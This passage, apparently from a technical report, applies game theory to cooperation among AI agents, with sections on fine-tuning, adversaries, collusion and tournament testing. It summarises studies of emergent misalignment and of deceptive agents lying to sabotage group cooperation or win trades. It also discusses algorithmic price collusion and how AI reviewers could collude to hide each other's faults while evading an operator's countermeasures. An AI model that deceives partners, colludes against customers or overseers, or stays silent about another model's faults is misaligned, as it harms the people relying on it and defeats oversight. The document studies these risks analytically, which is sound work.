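Learning can also settle into a group of strategies without settling on one. Subsets of the players' actions, one for each player, are closed under better replies if, whenever everyone plays within them, any strategy that does at least as well as a player's current one is also in that player's subset. The players' full action sets always meet this condition, so only the smallest closed sets are informative.

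| Game | Smallest closed sets |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Mutual cooperation; mutual safety |
| Joining game | Join and cooperate |
| Mediator game without a fee | Mutual delegation |
| Mediator game with a small fee | Mutual delegation; mutual defection |
| Cutting corners and checking | The whole game |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect | Mutual always-defect |

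Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that a set of this form is stable and attracting under regularised learning exactly when it is closed under better replies. The equivalence holds for regularisers that never let a probability fall to zero, such as the entropic regulariser. If a set closed under better replies contains only one strategy per player, it is a strict equilibrium.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative equilibrium can pass a strategic test and fail this one. A closed set that contains tit-for-tat must also contain always-cooperate, because always-cooperate earns as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does. It must then contain always-defect, which exploits always-cooperate. Mutual tit-for-tat is strategically stable, but learning agents are not guaranteed to return to it after a small disturbance, whereas they would return to mutual defection.

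Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull introduced these sets. Their 1993 working paper, *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, covers continuous-time processes in which a mixture of strategies with a higher payoff grows faster. The published version (1995) shows that if a set of this form is asymptotically stable in every process of a certain class, it contains a strategically stable set.

Later summaries overstate the result. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an equivalence, saying that such a set is strategically stable if and only if it is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. The original claim runs in only one direction, and mutual tit-for-tat is a counterexample to the converse. An assessor can infer that a set that is stable under learning contains a strategically stable set, but cannot infer that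 learning agents will stay in a set because it is strategically stable.

### Equilibria at a sharp corner

Agents often choose an action from a continuous range, such as a price or a share of a budget. Lotidis and colleagues studied local equilibria of such games, in which no agent gains by slightly changing its own action. They looked for equilibria that remain exactly where they are after any small change to the game. Strategic stability is less demanding, since it requires only that some equilibrium remain nearby.

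If a change counts as small whenever it alters payoffs only slightly, no equilibrium stays exactly in place under every small change. Suppose an agent decides what share x of its computing budget to contribute to a joint project and earns 2x, so contributing everything is best. The operator then adds a charge of 0.01 × e^(400(x − 1)). This charge is close to zero for most values of x and never exceeds 0.01, but near x = 1 it rises at a rate of 4, twice as fast as the benefit. The agent now does best by contributing about 99.8%. The same construction works however small the maximum charge is. If an agent's payoff is instead flat at the equilibrium, as at the top of a hill, adding a small constant slope is enough to move the best action.

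An assessor who needs only nearly full contributions could ignore a shift of 0.2%. But the construction shows that payoff differences are the wrong measure of distance for this test. Lotidis and colleagues use gradients, the rates at which each agent's payoff changes with its own action. Two games are close if these rates are similar everywhere. By this measure the steep charge is a large change, because it alters the gradient at x = 1 by 4 even if the charge never exceeds a millionth of a point.

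An equilibrium x* survives every sufficiently small change in gradients exactly when there is some m > 0 such that

⟨v(x*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖ for every permitted direction z.

The vector v(x*) contains the agents' gradients, and the left side is the rate at which payoffs change when agents move in direction z. Moving away must lower payoffs at a rate of at least m per unit of distance. This can happen only at a sharp corner of the range of actions. Anywhere else, an agent could move in two opposite directions, and a payoff that falls steadily in one would rise in the other. In the budget example m is 2, so full contribution remains an equilibrium if the gradient changes by less than 2.

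Strict equilibria of finite games are sharp corners if an action is defined as the probability of each choice. At mutual cooperation in the stag hunt, an agent loses 2 points per unit of probability it shifts to playing safe. By contrast, the production game that Yao and colleagues gave to Gemini agents has an equilibrium in the middle of the range of outputs. If the agents play once, each produces 5 units at equilibrium, and a tax of 0.03 per unit would lower this to 4.99.

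Lotidis and colleagues then proved that agents using follow-the-regularised-leader converge to a sharp-corner equilibrium, with probability as near to one as desired, if their learning rate is small enough and they start close enough. This holds for every regulariser the paper considers, whether the agents have noisy gradients or only their own payoffs. The learning rate can stay constant, which suits practical training better than a rate that keeps falling. With the entropic regulariser and a range bounded by flat sides, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically.

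Noise does little harm because the agent acts on a running total of its signals. Suppose an agent's payoff equals its contribution x, which can be at most 1, and each signal adds or subtracts 2 from the true gradient of 1. An agent that adjusts x after each signal with a learning rate of 0.1 falls back from 1 to 0.9 half the time, so it never settles. An agent that adds up its signals, scaled by the same rate, has a total of about 10 after 100 rounds. With the regulariser based on squares, it contributes everything whenever the total exceeds 1, so one bad signal doesn't change its contribution. Lotidis and colleagues make this comparison with noise of exactly 1, which is too small to push the first agent back, but any noise larger than the gradient has the effect they describe.

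If an equilibrium is not at a sharp corner, convergence can depend on details of the algorithm. Under persistent noise, agents have no chance of converging to an equilibrium in the interior of the range. Lotidis and colleagues construct a one-player game with an equilibrium at a corner that is not sharp. The agent always converges to it with one regulariser and never with the entropic one. An assessor who looked only at the payoffs could not tell these two cases apart.

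### How far fine-tuning moves an agent

All these guarantees apply to agents whose behaviour is already close to the equilibrium, so it matters how far an update moves them. Suppose two agents in the stag hunt are learning at the same rate, in small steps, with the entropic regulariser, when an update suddenly lowers the first agent's cooperation rate. Both then continue to learn.

| Second agent's cooperation rate at the update | Cooperation recovers if the first agent's rate is above |
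|---|---|
| 99.9% | 19% |
| 99% | 35% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |

A long record of cooperation keeps the second agent's score for cooperating high, which gives the first agent time to relearn to cooperate. But if the agents are copies and get the same update, their cooperation rates fall together, and cooperation ends if those rates drop below 80%. The limit is also 80% if the developer freezes the first agent after the update, because the second agent can then learn only from that fixed behaviour.

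Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on prompts about subjects such as crime and stereotypes. Training instead on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 0.39. Jan Betley and colleagues coined the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful.

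Further training on correct answers to the same questions did not fully reverse the effect. Average harmfulness was still 0.43, although the largest model recovered best, falling from 0.80 to 0.18. These scores overstate typical behaviour, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers and counted only the worst of ten responses. The researchers also did not test cooperation, but an assessor still can't assume that training on an unrelated subject leaves an agent's strategy nearly unchanged.

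Fine-tuning can also change what an agent appears to value, and so change the game it is playing. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves before the other. It cooperated 97% of the time when moving first and 98% after its partner had cooperated, compared with 30% and 31% for people. Its choices hardly varied with the payoffs. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of synthetic examples from economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and a second, "moral" version learned to give some weight to what it would earn if everyone acted as it did.

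The weight κ on the moral consideration can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, while defecting against one is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant if κ is above one half. An assessor should analyse the result as a new game, not as a disturbance to the old one.

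The training also changed the agents' behavior on tasks outside the training examples. When Lu and colleagues had the agents set prices in a market with two sellers, under a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the equilibrium price, the moral version charged well below it, and unmodified GPT-4o charged slightly above it. Fine-tuning for morality made an agent less cooperative towards the other seller, which benefited customers.

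### Training language models on social dilemmas

Developers can also train language models directly on the payoffs of a game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) did this with models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In one task, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers labelled the actions A and B and left out the name of the game so that the models could not simply recall it.

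Piche and colleagues began with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever raises an agent's own reward and treats the partner as part of the environment. All the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings drifted down to it. A fixed ten-round match gives agents a reason to defect near the end, but they found no difference in the results when the match length was random.

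The same decline appeared in a task called Trust-and-Split. Each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. The agents exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. Both do best over time if they reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the agent that values it more. After ordinary training, the agents reported their hands honestly but asked for all the coins.

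Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the partner's rewards into account. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than average. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's action in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k.

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ discounts distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has recently done well, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

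Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values for the prisoner's dilemma. If cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, ordinary training discourages it. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.43, so the total is +1.43 and training encourages cooperation. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and training discourages cooperation.

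With this method, Qwen 2.5 7B learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Across three training runs per version, it averaged 2.96 points a round against itself, and exactly 1 when the researchers set β to zero. The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents come from ordinary training, and the unconditional cooperators from training on the sum of both agents' rewards.

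| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator, cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

If these averages are the payoffs, mutual Advantage Alignment is a strict equilibrium, but so is mutual greed. Advantage Alignment does better than greed if the partner uses Advantage Alignment more than about 10% of the time. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, which helps to stop them from spreading by drift.

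The averages don't show that two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greed. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. A developer who trained only once would have had roughly a one in four chance of getting a greedy agent. The method also failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed after about 400 training steps.

Piche and colleagues tested whether further learning could undermine the strategy by training new agents to maximise their own reward against a fixed opponent. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort learned to win more coins, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock, while one trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment agent itself was not trained further in this test. If its developer kept training it only for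 its own reward, the pressure that had made the other models greedy would return.

### Updates that no theorem covers

Follow-the-regularised-leader keeps a separate score for each action in one fixed game, whereas training changes weights that a language model uses in every game. The drift to defection in these experiments resembles the prediction for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual always-defect was the only smallest closed set, but the theorem does not imply that this drift will occur. Advantage Alignment is even further from the theory because each agent's update depends on its partner's rewards.

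| Kind of update | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| Continuous selection or imitation in a finite game | A set of strategies that is stable in every process of the class contains a strategically stable set |
| Running scores for each action in a finite game | Strict equilibria and sets closed under better replies attract nearby play |
| Running totals of gradients over a continuous range | Sharp-corner equilibria attract nearby play |
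| Direct gradient steps without a running total | No general guarantee; noise can keep agents away even from a sharp corner |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model's weights, including Advantage Alignment | None |
| Fine-tuning on other data, or replacing the model | None |
| Changes in behaviour during a conversation | None |

Behaviour can change within a conversation even though the weights stay fixed. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four models personality questionnaires before and after they played five-round, three-player social dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness score fell by 17 percentage points after games in which all players had the same instructions, and by 32 points when one opponent was told to win by any means. GPT-OSS-120B expressed more willingness to cooperate with other AI systems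 after playing.

Repeating the system prompt at every turn worsened Llama's decline to 46 points, while adding statements that described the model's original traits limited it to 6. A model's answers can differ from how it plays, so an assessor would need to count its actual moves both at the start of long conversations and late in them.

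## Adversaries, coalitions and collusion

Mistakes, price changes and retraining can end cooperation unintentionally, but an adversary wants it to fail, and the standard tests do not cover this case. Trembling-hand perfection and strategic stability concern disturbances that become arbitrarily small, but an attacker can run as many agents as it can afford. Invasion tests assume that strategies with low payoffs become less common, but an attacker may keep its agents running at a loss. An attacker can also choose its targets and coordinate several agents, while Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone.

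### A committed minority in the stag hunt

Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt, and an attacker controls 15 of them, which always play safe. Cooperating still earns the other 85 more on average than playing safe (7.65 versus 7.15). If the attacker controls 25, cooperating earns 6.75 and playing safe earns 7.25, so the other 75 switch to playing safe. Removing the attacker's agents afterwards does not restore cooperation, because every remaining agent now faces partners that play safe.

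The 20% threshold is the invasion barrier from an earlier section, but staying below it gives less protection against an attacker than against ordinary newcomers. Fifteen ordinary newcomers would earn less than the residents and dwindle, but the attacker's 15 agents remain. They use up most of the group's tolerance for mistakes, so the other agents can err only 5.9% of the time, instead of 20%, before cooperation stops being worthwhile.

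In the ring of 20 agents described earlier, an agent plays safe if at least one neighbour does. The attacker therefore needs just one agent to switch the whole ring to safe play in ten periods.

### Coalitions and arbitrary players

In 1959, Aumann introduced strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is a strong equilibrium because 9 is the highest payoff in the game, but mutual safety is not, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. Strong equilibrium therefore distinguishes these two outcomes, which the tests based on small trembles and payoff changes could not do.

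Strong Nash equilibrium is often too demanding, though. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only joint changes that would themselves survive further deviations by the members. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate. In the stag hunt, neither player would gain by breaking an agreement to hunt stag, so the equilibrium in which both choose the safe option is not coalition-proof.

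Both concepts assume that deviating players want to gain. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, added players with unknown aims, and defined two properties:

- An equilibrium is **k-resilient** if no coalition of up to k players can change its strategies so that any member gains.
- It is **t-immune** if nobody else ends up worse off, whatever up to t players do.

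The first definition counts a coalition's deviation even if only one member gains, because that member may have hijacked or threatened the others. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) calls this strong resilience, and uses plain resilience when every member must gain. In that paper, a (k, t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can deviate so that every member gains, whatever t other players do, even if they help the coalition. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust.

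An equilibrium can be resilient to coalitions of any size without being immune to even one deviator. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes agents at a bargaining table who get 2 each if they all stay. If any leave, the leavers get 1 and the rest get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. With 100 agents that leave independently, staying is worthwhile only if each leaves less than 0.7% of the time.

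### Testing mutual delegation

The table applies these properties to the mediator game without a fee, including the option to cooperate directly, and to the stag hunt.

| Equilibrium | 2-resilient if every member must gain | 2-resilient if one gain is enough | 1-immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delegate | Yes | No | No, a player can fall from 3 to 1 |
| Both defect (mediator game) | No | No | Yes |
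| Both cooperate (stag hunt) | Yes | Yes | No, a player can fall from 9 to 0 |
| Both play safe (stag hunt) | No | No | No, a player can fall from 8 to 7 |

Two delegating players cannot both get more than 3. But if one defects and the other cooperates directly, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Bribery would not produce this outcome, because the first player gains only 2 from it and the second loses 3. An attacker that controls both agents and cares about only one of their payoffs could produce it. The platform could prevent this by removing the option to cooperate directly, which no rational player would use.

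The mediator game has no (1, 1)-robust equilibrium. Mutual delegation is not immune, and mutual defection fails because a player whose partner delegates would do better to delegate too. The 2006 formula for (k, t)-robustness did not state immunity as a separate condition. Mutual delegation satisfies that formula for k = t = 1 because delegating is a best reply to anything the partner does, though this stops being true if there is even a small fee for delegating.

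In larger groups, an attacker can use the mediator's punishments to harm other agents. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* gives the example of agents reserving restaurants. If one agent refuses to delegate, a punishing mediator sends every delegating agent to that agent's restaurant, crowding it for everyone. This deters an agent that wants a good table, but an agent that wants to harm the others can do so just by refusing to delegate.

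Compensation is an alternative to punishment. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that a mediator can turn any pure Nash equilibrium into dominant strategies by promising payments that it doesn't have to make if everyone follows the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the mediator could guarantee 9 points to anyone who cooperates with a partner that plays safe. Cooperation would then be dominant and 1-immune. But if 15 of the 100 agents always played safe, the mediator would have to pay each cooperator an average of 1.35 points per game, so the attacker could try to bankrupt it.

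An attacker could also take over the mediator. Suppose that with probability s the mediator secretly works for the partner, so it defects for the partner and cooperates for the victim. Delegating then earns 3(1 − s) on average and defecting earns 1, so delegating is still better if s is below 2/3. A single pair can therefore tolerate a high risk of takeover, but an attacker that takes over a shared mediator can exploit every pair that uses it.

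Players can sometimes replace a mediator with a protocol for exchanging messages among themselves. Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players this takes in general. The table gives the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested deviator and one player who behaves arbitrarily.

| Players | What else they need |
|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing |
| 6 | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators |
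| 5 | A broadcast channel or cryptography, if a small gain from deviating is acceptable |
| 3 | Cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, with the same allowance |

These results cover mediators that only give advice. The mediator in the mediator game acts for the players, and they cannot replace it by exchanging messages, because each player would still prefer to defect afterwards. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves produce the same payoffs without a mediator, but an attacker could then target the programs.

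### Attacks on groups of language models

One deceptive agent can defeat a project that needs everyone to cooperate. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models play a four-player stag hunt for five rounds. Each model got 10 if all four cooperated. Otherwise, cooperators got 0 and models that played safe got 3. Each model broadcast one word before acting. When no model was deceptive, all four cooperated in 77% of rounds. When one model always promised to cooperate and then played safe, the rate was necessarily 0%.

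The other models' responses were less predictable. They cooperated in 98% of their choices in the first round, 43% in the second and still 38% in the last, although cooperating could not earn anything. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently to safe play, and models of this type averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate, and their type averaged 0.45.

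Cooperation could still be profitable with a deceiver that played safe only half the time. If each of the other two honest agents cooperates with probability h, an honest agent expects to earn 10 × 0.5h² by cooperating, which is more than the 3 it earns by playing safe if h is above 77%. The honest agents started at 97%, but their reactions to the deceiver brought this down to 48% by the fifth round, which made cooperation unprofitable. The whole group cooperated in only 12% of rounds.

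Groups without a deceiver also mostly stopped cooperating when El Mir and colleagues told them that each agent could see only its two neighbours' messages. Group cooperation was 5%, compared with 100% when the researchers hid the same messages without saying so and also did not state the number of players. An attacker might therefore do damage just by making agents aware that they cannot see some messages.

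Agents that can choose their partners have more protection. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, and it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added simple programs that always cheated, until 16 of the 34 traders were cheaters. They compared seven mechanisms with a market that had only messaging.

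Honest agents' average utility over the whole run was 1,556 with mediation, compared with 1,209 with messages alone. Contracts had done well in the matrix games of Tewolde and colleagues, but here honest agents averaged only 1,130 with them. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and breached 21% of those that fell due. Mediation needed only one extra action per trade, and once both sides had delegated, neither could cheat.

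Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and refined their instructions over six versions. The strongest attack combined misleading messages about other traders' intentions with offers meant to waste honest agents' effort. It reduced honest agents' utility to 1,350, 13.3% lower than with the simple cheats, mainly because honest agents traded less with one another. The size of this loss is quite uncertain, because each condition ran only once and the first version of the attack appeared to raise utility by 14%. Still, honest agents kept earning positive utility when nearly half the traders were against them, far beyond the 20% that a randomly matched stag hunt tolerates.

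How much harm an opponent does can depend on whether it cares about its own results. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) pitted three cooperators against three free-riders. A language model revised each side's written rules in turn over 30 generations. Contributions to a shared pot were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, and agents could pay to punish one another. The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78.

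The scoring gave the free-riders a reason to contribute, so this result may not show cooperation surviving an arms race. Each side got up to 0.5 for use of the pot and an automatic 0.3 for survival, and lost up to 0.2 for free-riding among its own members. The maximum was therefore 0.8, and the free-riders could approach it only by contributing. When Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded the free-riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, that score averaged 0.20 over the 21 generations that ran correctly, less than the automatic 0.3.

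In a separate grid-world, the researchers made attackers depend on teamwork by cutting the success rate of a lone attack from 25% to 5% and raising that of a coordinated attack to 60%. The cooperators' average lead grew from 0.27 to 0.66 because the attackers rarely managed to coordinate.

### When a committed minority does not tip the group

A payoff table can also overstate how easily a group switches from one behavior to another. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied 12 Llama 3.1 8B agents deciding whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. An agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for differing, so everyone escalating and everyone dismissing are both strict equilibria. Best-responding agents would switch once more than half their partners did, and would not switch back when the attackers left.

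The researchers first let the honest agents interact for 15 rounds, and measured how often an agent dismissed the alert after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals in its last five meetings. They then calculated what would happen if k of the 12 agents always dismissed it. If honest agents dismiss with probability m, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is roughly

((12 − k)m + k)/12.

The forecast is the value of m that stays the same when agents respond to that share as they did before the attack. With four attackers, the forecast is 0.65, and at that value about 77% of the choices an agent sees are dismissals. The measured rates for two, four and five attackers were 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68, all within 0.008 of the forecasts.

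Honest agents shifted their behaviour gradually, and when the attackers left, even after 30 rounds of pressure, the honest agents' average behaviour returned towards its original level. The fitted response was too gentle to support a second stable state, although the statistical uncertainty does not exclude one. Magistrali and Shani ran the population experiments with only one model, and other models barely varied their answers in preliminary tests. An assessor could use the same method on other agents, since it requires only records from before an attack.

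### Price collusion

Sellers that collude to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. A regulator wants this cooperation to fail, so in this case a wider margin or a higher invasion barrier means more danger.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses what happens when a human seller joins AI sellers that collude on price. In its model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Each round, every seller sets a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller serves all the customers. Competition in a single round pushes the price close to 0. In a long repeated game, AI sellers can sustain a price of 1, for example by threatening to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts.

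One seller then starts setting prices by hand. Collina and colleagues represent this person as a no-regret learner, who does about as well as the best fixed price would have done. Suppose ten sellers had shared the market equally, earning 0.1 each per round. Because the arrangement was an equilibrium, the human cannot earn noticeably more than 0.1 by leaving it. The other sellers' lowest price can therefore exceed 0.5 in at most about 20% of rounds, since otherwise always charging 0.5 would have earned more than 0.1. Applying the same limit to every price gives an average market price of at most

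0.1 × (1 + ln 10) ≈ 0.33.

In general, the price falls to roughly (1 + ln N)/N if the human replaces a seller whose profit was no higher than the median. With 100 sellers this is about 0.06. The threats that hold the arrangement together also bring prices down when someone ignores them. If M sellers become no-regret learners, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whichever sellers they are and whatever the others do. This bound is 0.74 for two learners and 0.09 for five.

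The price can still stay close to 1 in two cases. The first is when the human replaces the most profitable seller, because the other sellers may have directed their threats mainly at one another. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators pay attention to less profitable sellers as well as dominant ones. The second is when the AI sellers notice the human and settle on a new equilibrium, since they no longer have to carry out their old threats. Adapting to a partner's deviation generally helps preserve cooperation, which here means keeping the price high.

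These are theoretical results, and real customers do not all switch to the cheapest seller. But Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which prices rose as more sellers adopted algorithms, which is consistent with human sellers holding prices down.

### Models that check each other's work

The collusion that Duclaux and colleagues feared could be a stag hunt between two reviewers, where cooperating means staying silent about the other's faults and playing safe means reporting them. Mutual silence is then a strict equilibrium that survives an error rate of up to 20%.

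The operator can break the reviewers' mutual silence by pairing them more than 20% of the time with a partner that always reports, provided they cannot recognise that partner. It could also raise the reward for reporting a silent partner from 7 to more than 9, so that mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium. Reviewers that can read each other's code could get around the first measure by staying silent only with partners whose code also commits them to silence. The higher reward would not reliably stop such reviewers either, because a reviewer that switched to reporting would lose its partner's silence.

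## Testing language models: estimated games and tournament results

Most of the payoff tables so far came from a description of the game. With language models, an assessor usually has to measure the payoffs, because nobody can work out in advance how two models will play a long match. An estimated game is a small payoff table built from these measurements. Each row and column represents a real agent, and each cell holds the row agent's average payoff against the column agent.

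### Building the table

1. Choose a few representative agents. An agent here means a model together with its prompt, tools and settings.
2. Play every pairing many times, including each agent against a copy of itself.
3. Enter the average payoffs with their standard errors. The errors should come from differences between matches, because rounds within a match depend on one another.
4. Run the tests, then repeat them on tables recalculated from random resamples of the matches. This shows how often each result changes.
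5. Add a new agent, preferably one built to exploit the agents that did best, and start again.

Tewolde and colleagues ran their selection simulation for CoopEval on payoffs measured in this way.

The number of possible matches grows quickly with the number of players in a game. Twenty agents form 210 pairings in a two-player game, and five agents can fill the seats of a six-player game in 210 ways. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) cut such a game to 55 combinations by seating at most two different models together.

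### Why the table must be small

Even with unlimited matches, some of the tests become impractical on a large table. With two players, the dominance test described earlier and restated in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) quickly checks whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. With three players, *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) proves that any method that was always quick would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no quick method is known. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the three-player check as exactly as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Checking for proper equilibrium is already hard with two players.

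Teams of agents with a shared goal play the simplest kind of potential game, in which a single function rises by exactly as much as any player gains by changing its own action. In results first released in November 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete when a compact formula gives the payoffs. PLS is the class of problems that a computer can solve by making small improvements until none is left, though this may take exponentially many steps. Finding any pure Nash equilibrium of these games is also PLS-complete, so requiring perfection does not make the search harder in this sense.

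Checking an existing equilibrium can be harder than finding a new one. If three agents have identical payoffs and the full payoff table is available, an assessor can find a perfect equilibrium by giving every action a small minimum probability and choosing the cell that then has the highest payoff. But deciding whether some other pure equilibrium is perfect is hard. Assessors usually face the second problem, because the agents have already settled on an arrangement.

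Testing just one very small tremble on a computer is also an unreliable shortcut. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games with 4n + 1 players in which trembles as small as 1 in 2^(2ⁿ) still produce misleading equilibria. With 21 players, for example, a tremble of one in four billion can produce an equilibrium in which some player's probabilities differ by one half from those in every equilibrium of the original game.

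Evolutionary stability is hard to check even with two players. Proving that a strategy is evolutionarily stable means ruling out every mixture as a successful mutant, while a single successful mutant disproves it. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2015) proves that this check is coNP-complete, even when both players always get the same payoff. Deciding whether a game has any evolutionarily stable strategy is harder still, because every candidate requires its own search for mutants. *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2018) places this problem one level higher, in the class Σ₂ᴾ. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Blanc and Hansen, 2022) shows that with more than two players, even checking a given strategy becomes a problem about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers.

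Deciding whether a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy can remain hard even with approximate payoffs. Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017), in *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide*, prove this for a wide range of games whose payoffs vary within certain intervals. Checking every combination of strategies also soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows from seven with three strategies to more than a billion with 30. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that in games with several moves, the number of strategies can itself grow exponentially with the size of the game tree.

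These results describe the worst case, and the hard cases involve mixed strategies and tied payoffs. An assessor can check whether a pure strategy forms a strict equilibrium with itself by reading just one column of the payoff table, and any strategy that passes is evolutionarily stable.

### Two payoff tables from a 2026 tournament

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026) provides suitable data. It uses a method that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. Each model writes complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than choosing one action at a time, and a model then turns these strategies into Python programs.

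Four models each wrote programs for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The Default prompt describes the game directly, and the Prose prompt disguises it as a situation such as a trade negotiation. Under the Refine prompt, the model criticises and rewrites its first answer. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An "aggressive agent" draws one of the 25 aggressive programs at random for each match, and cooperative and neutral agents draw from their own 25 in the same way.

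The table gives average payoffs per round for two of the twelve model-prompt pairs, leaving out neutral agents.

| Agent | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose: aggressive** | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose: cooperative** | 0.985 | 2.574 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default: aggressive** | 1.000 | 1.893 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default: cooperative** | 1.890 | 2.982 |

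The Gemini table is a stag hunt. Against an aggressive partner, aggression earns 0.305 more, and against a cooperative partner, cooperation earns 0.778 more. If a share x of the population is cooperative, cooperation does better when

0.778x > 0.305(1 − x), so x > 0.305/1.083 ≈ 28%.

Both types are evolutionarily stable, and both uniform populations pass the tests based on trembles and small payoff changes. Cooperation is risk dominant because cooperators need to make up only 28% of the population for cooperation to be the better choice. In the Claude table, cooperation does better against both types, so it is strictly dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

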